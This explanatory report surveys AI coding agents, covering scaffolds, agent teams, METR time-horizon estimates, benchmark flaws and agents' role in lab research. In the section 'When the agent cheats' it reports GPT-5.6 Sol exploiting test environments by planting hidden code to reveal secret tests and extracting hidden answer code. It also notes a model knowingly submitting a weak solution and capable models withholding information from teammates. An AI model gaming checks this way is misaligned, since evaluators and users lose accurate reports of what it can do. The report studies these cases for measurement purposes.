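METR, a research group that tests AI agents, has made similar comparisons with stronger models. It measures each model's time horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour has a time horizon of one hour. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* described the group's move from its own testing software, Vivaria, to a widely used alternative, Inspect. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, all well within the wide margins of error. A more sensitive task-by-task comparison showed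 that o3 and the older GPT-4o did perform better in Vivaria. METR took this as evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. When METR ran three of the models on an updated set of tasks, the differences nearly vanished.

Some people doubt that plain scaffolds show what agents can do in practice. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the recent progress came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, rather than from better models. It also argued that METR missed this progress by not testing those agents, but a reply pointed out that METR had tested both.

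*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares those two scaffolds with METR's own, a plain ReAct loop and the more elaborate Triframe. Before every action in Triframe, one model call gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in the ReAct loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of the repeated resamples METR used to gauge uncertainty. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of resamples, but neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

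In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, whereas METR's tests run unattended. The essay could therefore be right about everyday programming even though the products give no clear advantage on a task that an agent does alone.

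Some apparent scaffold effects are bugs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, some with both a specialized scaffold and a general-purpose one. While reading the logs, its team discovered that data had leaked into one specialized scaffold for a customer-service benchmark, and it threw out those results. METR found the opposite kind of fault in its scoring software, which rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks. Differences between scaffolds can also distort comparisons between models. The leaderboard team found that earlier work had tested four or more of its nine models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. Many older rankings of models therefore partly reflected differences between scaffolds.

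### Planning and recovery move into the model

In early coding agents, the scaffold determined much of the method. According to the survey by Li, Guo and colleagues, one system always located the fault, repaired it, and then validated the repair. Another gave four agents different roles in a software team and had them hold meetings. Fixed steps make a system more predictable, but they can't handle a case like the time-zone error in step 7, where the right move was to abandon a fix and go back.

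Developers now train models directly on this kind of work. A model tries to fix a real bug in an isolated environment, and software runs the tests. In the simplest method, developers keep the attempts that passed and train the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful attempts. An attempt still counts as a success if the model made a mistake, noticed it and fixed it, so the model gets practice at recovering from mistakes, which GPT-4 apparently lacked when it powered AutoGPT in 2023.

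The results from Fan and colleagues fit this account, since their strongest models could do without a planning tool and their weakest couldn't. They don't prove it, because the Nemotron models also differ in size. The smallest model's failures show the effect of training more directly. When the researchers removed its file tools, it kept trying to call tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its command-line-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended that way. Training had apparently taught it habits specific to one kind of scaffold along with the general skill.

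However good the model becomes, the scaffold still has to run the commands and fit the history into the context window. It also has to enforce limits that people wouldn't want to leave to the model, such as which folders the agent may change and how much it may spend.

### Teams of agents

The subagent in step 3 saved space by reading 60 files so that the main agent didn't have to. Developers can extend this idea to a team of agents, in which a lead agent divides up the work and workers do the parts in parallel. The team can read far more text than fits into one context window, but the lead agent receives only what the workers report.

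Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, studied when this is worth the money. Their main benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks. In each task, an agent can run a program and read its documentation, but not its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then compare the two programs and give a score between 0 and 1.

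The researchers used three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol (the strongest and most expensive), Terra, and Luna (the weakest and cheapest). They also varied whether the lead handed over planning (including finding out what the program does), writing the code, or checking it. In the teams below, the lead waits for its workers to finish before it continues.

| Set-up | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
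| Sol alone, brief instructions | 0.521 | $0.24 |
| Sol alone, detailed instructions | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Sol team, brief instructions | 0.618 | $1.28 |
| Sol team, workers at every stage | 0.631 | $2.29 |
| Sol team, workers for planning only | 0.634 | $1.12 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers for planning only | 0.601 | $0.40 |
| Terra team, workers at every stage | 0.536 | $0.94 |

All-Sol teams beat Sol working alone, but they generally cost three to seven times as much and were usually slower, despite working in parallel. The cheapest improvement was better instructions, which raised the single agent's score by 0.056 for an extra 14 cents. When the lead had brief instructions and kept working while its workers ran, the team cost $0.91 and scored only 0.559, lower than a single agent with detailed instructions. In the runs the researchers inspected, such a lead often acted on partial results or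 finished the task before its workers did.

Planning was the best use of money. Using workers only for planning gave about the same score as using them throughout, at half the cost. The hard part of ProgramBench is discovering how the original program behaves, and several workers can try out different features at once. The planners could also be much cheaper than the lead. Luna planners raised Sol's score by more than 2 points for about two extra cents per task, but when Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. With 16 Luna planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Adding coders or checkers stopped helping once there were four.

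The best use of workers depends on the task and the model. On Commit0, a smaller benchmark, the agent starts from a skeleton of the finished code that already contains much of the plan, and workers helped most with writing the code. Claude Opus 4.7, given brief instructions, started workers in fewer than half of its tasks and did no better with a team than alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 used workers readily, but its teams cost about twice as much as a single agent and scored no higher.

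Samway and colleagues did not match budgets, so their results don't show that a team beats a single agent, or several solo attempts, using the same total number of tokens. The same problem affects Anthropic's multi-agent research system (2025), in which a lead agent sends subagents to search for information in parallel. Anthropic reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so better results may come mostly from the extra computation rather than from teamwork.

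*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. It matched budgets by giving a single agent as many steps in total as a whole team. On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%), but the results varied enormously.

On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent, averaging 0.63 instead of 0.35. One worker could read the news about a company while another went through its official filings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory, although every worker could already see the inventory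 and looking up the recipe took no time. Only the third worker did anything necessary, and the messages between workers took up steps that a single agent could have used for the task. On SWE-bench Verified, teams did 2% to 15% worse, though the sample was only 20 bugs.

Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes this threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal law. In Samway and colleagues' ProgramBench experiment, teams helped Sol even though it scored above 0.5 alone. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since ProgramBench gives partial credit, but the budgets may explain much of the difference between the findings. Under a fixed budget, each worker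 uses steps that the lead agent could have taken, whereas workers in the ProgramBench experiment brought extra computation.

Poor communication can also cancel out the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told groups of agents to maximize the group's revenue. Groups running on o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while those running on the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it. In Samway and colleagues' experiment, letting agents message each other while they worked left the scores of Sol and Terra teams about the same and lowered those of Luna teams.

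Working in teams is one way for weaker models to catch up with a stronger one at a higher cost (claim (b) from the start of this report). *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams of small models beat much larger models working alone on questions that required a lot of searching and tool use, even when the larger models had the same kind of access to tools. The coordinating model's ability mattered most, and reasoning by the workers helped little or even made results worse.

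On ProgramBench, teams of weaker models didn't match a stronger model working alone. The Terra team in the table cost about two and a half times as much as Sol alone with detailed instructions, and scored 4 points lower. Sol's tokens cost about twice as much as Terra's, but Sol was cheaper overall because it needed far fewer of them.

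## How long a software task can agents finish on their own?

In late 2026, the best agents succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a human expert roughly a working week. This holds for tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check on the result. Agents succeed four times in five only on much shorter tasks. Human reviewers also reject a lot of code that passes its tests.

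The working-week figure is a time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. Time horizons have become the most widely cited measure of agents' progress, so it matters how METR calculates them and how wrong they could be.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as skilled contractors with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, METR paid them extra for speed or success. People failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

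The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. The contractors have never seen the project, which tends to make tasks look longer. In the earlier calendar program example, a newcomer would have to search for all 14 places that use the old data file, which the maintainer would already know.

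Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. This is a logistic fit on the logarithm of human time. Only the ratio t/h matters, so going from a one-hour task to a two-hour one reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

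METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours and implies a β of about 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts success on about 70% of attempts at three-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks.

The 12 hours are how long the tasks take people, which is a measure of their difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. An agent that runs for 12 hours could have a horizon of a few minutes. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

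### From minutes to a working week

The first set of tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours. On those tasks, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

In version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the number of tasks to 228. The number estimated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at seven months. Measured from 2023 it was 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161, and from 2024 it was 89 days.

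| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
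| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The first five rows are the January figures. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%.

The intervals widen down the table because the best models failed fewer and fewer of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally for this reason. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR put at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least sometimes and four reliably, according to Cotra's essay. In May, METR began warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

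Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore needed longer tasks for their update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks than those in the original set, and also open-ended tasks that need judgment, on which models were weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI launched Astra. This is roughly consistent with the working week reported for Astra, although the two results come from different sets of tasks.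 Most of the human times in the new set are again estimates.

### The half-life model

A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs, so a user would want to know how long a task an agent can do at 80% or 99%. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance:

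p = 2^(−t/h).

This is the earlier formula for compounding step errors, with human time in place of the number of steps. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Solving for t gives the longest task at which the agent reaches a chosen success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1/p).

At 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is about 0.32, which multiplied by 12 hours gives about 3.9 hours. The table compares the model's predictions with the logistic curve for Opus 4.6.

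| Success rate | Half-life model, 12-hour horizon | Logistic curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | about 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | about 20 seconds |

The 99% horizons in the bottom row are too uncertain to rely on. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The 80% row has more data behind it, and there the half-life model predicts a horizon more than three times as long as the measured one. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* also gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, while the half-life model predicts 93 minutes.

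Part of the mismatch comes from the way METR fits its curve. Models sometimes fail even very short tasks, and a few such failures flatten the curve, which pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed everything under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is much closer to METR's result than it was before the change.

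METR also tried a Weibull curve, which resembles the half-life model but lets the rate of fatal mistakes rise or fall as a task gets longer. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the usual curve. With a correction for errors in the human times, it gave Opus 4.6 horizons of 6 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80%. A constant half-life would put the 80% horizon at about 2 hours 12 minutes, so some of the mismatch remains.

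A likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, it will succeed about half the time on five-hour tasks but reach 80% only on tasks of about 45 minutes. A single half-life of five hours would predict 80% success on tasks of more than an hour and a half. As tasks get longer, the agent's average success rate drops quickly because it fails the tasks with the one-hour half-life, then levels off because it can still do the others.

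Ord's model could therefore hold for a single task but not for a collection of tasks. Rough data may not be enough to distinguish the curves. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both exponential decay and METR's logistic curve to results on mathematical programming puzzles. The two fits gave similar rankings of the AI models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

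### How firm are the estimates?

Much of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long tasks take people. METR found that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are also the most likely to have been overestimated, since overestimating a task makes it look longer. METR's very uncertain correction for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%.

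A handful of tasks can have just as large an effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to optimize something. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of work.

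The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's stronger contractors tended to do the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

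In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), they reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks using item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school exams that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

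Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the logistic baseline on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are models from the GPT-4 era. The two sets of curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. They also calculated an ability score for each system without converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly reproduced METR's chart. So METR may be measuring general ability at these tasks quite well, even where it is wrong to express that ability in minutes.

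They warn that difficulty might also level off, or climb steeply, for tasks longer than any in version 1.1. A month later, METR extended its tasks into that range. If difficulty levels off there, going from day-long to week-long tasks could be as small an advance as going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks.

### When the agent cheats

The scoring of cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than any of these corrections changes an estimate. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, as cheating. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

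| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The results differ so much because METR has few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative ones. The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, may give too low a number because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. But counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

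METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and the scores OpenAI supplied for Sol on other benchmarks, it concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. That judgment is reasonable, but METR used the trend to interpret a new measurement that was supposed to test it.

### Tasks unlike everyday work

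Critics also object that METR's tasks are too tidy. Each is self-contained, has precise instructions and is scored automatically, while a programmer's ordinary work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR agrees, and says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours than to an experienced employee's working day. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

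In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and nine minutes at Google.

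Naam derived the horizons in this comparison from another index of AI ability, which adds error, rather than from METR's measurements. A large gap is still to be expected if METR is right that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will vary by several orders of magnitude. A company deciding which jobs to hand to an agent would do better to use internal figures like OpenAI's and Google's.

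METR has also conceded that it needed more long tasks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the essay that criticized METR's choice of scaffolds, someone at METR agreed that Opus 4.6's true horizon was "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with version 1.1. They also mentioned a new set of much longer tasks, MirrorCode, but said these were less representative than the existing ones.

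### Projects that take weeks

MirrorCode is a joint benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 programs, including Unix utilities, programming language interpreters and bioinformatics tools. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months without AI.

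Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of the tasks in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI think a person would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). When the full benchmark came out in the summer of 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

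No model could complete the most complex programs, even with a generous budget. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that one run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many other software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 a task, so an agent there could run out of money long before finishing weeks of work.

A model's success at weeks of work on MirrorCode doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate of 12 hours for a model from the same family. A single success doesn't establish a 50% rate, and the estimate of how long the work would take a human is rough, ranging from 2 to 17 weeks. The tasks are also unusually well suited to agents, because the original program defines everything the new one should do and a test can catch any difference in output. The storage rewrite described earlier has no finished version to compare with, and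 the agent has to decide for itself what should happen when two people save at once.

### Code that passes its tests

Time horizons and MirrorCode both rely on automatic checks, which can be wrong in either direction. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bug reports used in several experiments described earlier, had been the standard test of coding agents. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had examined 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A model could therefore score higher because it had seen more of the answers in training, and a perfectly skilled model that hadn't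 seen them would still have failed some tasks.

Code that a project wouldn't want can also pass its tests. In August 2025, METR reported giving an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project's official version. It typically lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, or had other quality problems.

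METR followed this up in March 2026 with newer models and reviewers from the projects themselves. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, judged 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified bugs without relying on the automatic score. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists code quality and broken project conventions as the reasons. The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, accepting only 68% of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. METR's figure of about half allows for this. The agents also had only one try, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. Test scores therefore overstate how much finished work an agent delivers alone, but some of the rejected fixes might have needed only small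 changes.

Machine-checked proofs avoid the gaps in unit tests, but until recently they took too much work for most software projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

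People really use these libraries, but the guarantee is narrow. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. Each of the 123 proofs also covers far less of what the software is supposed to do than seL4's proof does.

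## How much of a research project can agents carry out on their own?

Agents can now do much of the programming, running and troubleshooting in a research project, but people still choose most of the questions and judge the results. The best evidence comes from AI research, because AI companies have begun to measure how their own staff use agents. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents working without any help finished a little under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

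OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of agents inside the company, uses Epoch AI's classification of AI research into six phases. The last column shows what a team would do in each phase to find out whether a language model learns more if it reads easy texts before hard ones.

| Phase | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on and what to continue | Pick this question over a dozen others |
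| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Choose a measure of difficulty and a fair comparison |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the program that sorts the texts |
| Run | Training runs, tests and hardware | Train two models and restart them after a chip fails |
| Analyze | Experiments, models and outside work | Work out whether the difference could be chance |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Write up the result and recommend whether to use it |

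The phases depend on each other, so an agent that can do four of the six can't do two thirds of a project on its own. For example, if the comparison in the design phase is unfair, the answer will be wrong even if the code is perfect and the training run goes smoothly.

### Two hours against thirty-two

An early comparison of agents with human researchers covered mainly the build and run phases. In November 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. Each task came with a poor but working solution and a way to score improvements, so METR had already chosen the question and the measure of success. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 meant matching a strong solution prepared by METR. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

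With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high. The fourfold lead at two hours exaggerates the gap, because everyone started from zero and a small lead over a low score makes a large ratio. But the agents clearly gained less from extra time than the experts did.

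The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and one wrote a faster program for graphics chips than any expert did. But they had difficulty using a long time budget. RE-Bench gave agents more time largely by letting them make more attempts and keeping the best one, which is parallel scaling. Each new attempt starts from nothing, while an expert in the sixth hour can use everything learned in the first five. For the agents of 2024, more time was therefore a poor substitute for the ability to build on earlier work.

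Agents have since become much better at this kind of task. METR's original time-horizon paper included the RE-Bench tasks, and the time horizon of the best models has risen from about an hour in early 2025 to roughly a working week. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, before its release. It judged the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result, partly because the model performed strongly on a task based on the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which is similar to the work in RE-Bench.

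On problems that come with a score, people probably now need well over eight hours to overtake agents. This is only an inference from time horizons, which aren't measured by giving people and agents equal time. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Researchers' everyday requests are less tidy than the tasks in RE-Bench. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

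Human direction was still important. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, so a count of successful tasks would greatly overstate how many the agents finished alone. This figure doesn't show how much of the work the agents did, because an intervention could be anything from a small correction to a rescue.

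OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure, which belongs to the build phase. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That small share alone doesn't prove that agents play a small role in planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

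The agents have been especially useful when something breaks. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those questions instead.

On November 18, OpenAI published newer figures in a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

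| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures suggest a much shorter time horizon than METR's tests do. If METR's curve passes through the two October results, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, the time horizon is a little over two hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. Both estimates are very rough because each uses only two points. Still, the October figure is about a twentieth of the working week that METR's tasks suggest for the best models. Much of the difference is probably because METR's tasks are tidier.

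Success also varied a lot by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Monitoring is part of the run phase and writing this code is part of the build phase, so even the phases where agents are strongest include work they usually can't finish alone.

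The rise since March has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have improved, or, as OpenAI itself cautions, researchers may have learned which tasks to give them. To illustrate the second effect, suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If a quarter of the tasks are routine, the overall success rate is about 23%. If researchers raise the routine share to 72%, the success rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

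Some evidence suggests that the change went the other way. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, which would tend to lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this, but a four-hour task can be routine or completely new.

OpenAI's method has other weaknesses. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Such outcomes are common in research, so the remaining tasks may be easier to judge than research as a whole. The November comparison used an updated method, so its percentages can't be used to extend the trends in the September charts.

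OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In mid-August, the research organization as a whole had used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from a little over $600 in August to $2,400. OpenAI warns that such increases may partly reflect more expensive models and changes in how agents behave. Running time also includes time agents spend on work that fails.

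In interviews, researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", large amounts of low-quality output. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas OpenAI asked about. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about the first stage of training. This is some evidence that agents have begun to contribute to the design phase, though helping to generate an insight is much less than directing a project. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

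### Who leads the work at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed regular public reporting on how much AI research is done by AI. The company rates each kind of task from 0 to 5. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's results, says that Claude led about 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it fully autonomously. To produce these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow categories.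 Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of Claude's involvement.

A task counts toward the 26% if Claude usually leads that kind of work, even if a person has to reject some of the results. The figure is therefore not a success rate and can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's own model also supplied the ratings, so the figure would be too high if the model overestimates its part in shared work. But if Anthropic used the same method in February, the same bias would have affected that rating too, so bias is less likely to explain the increase than the level.

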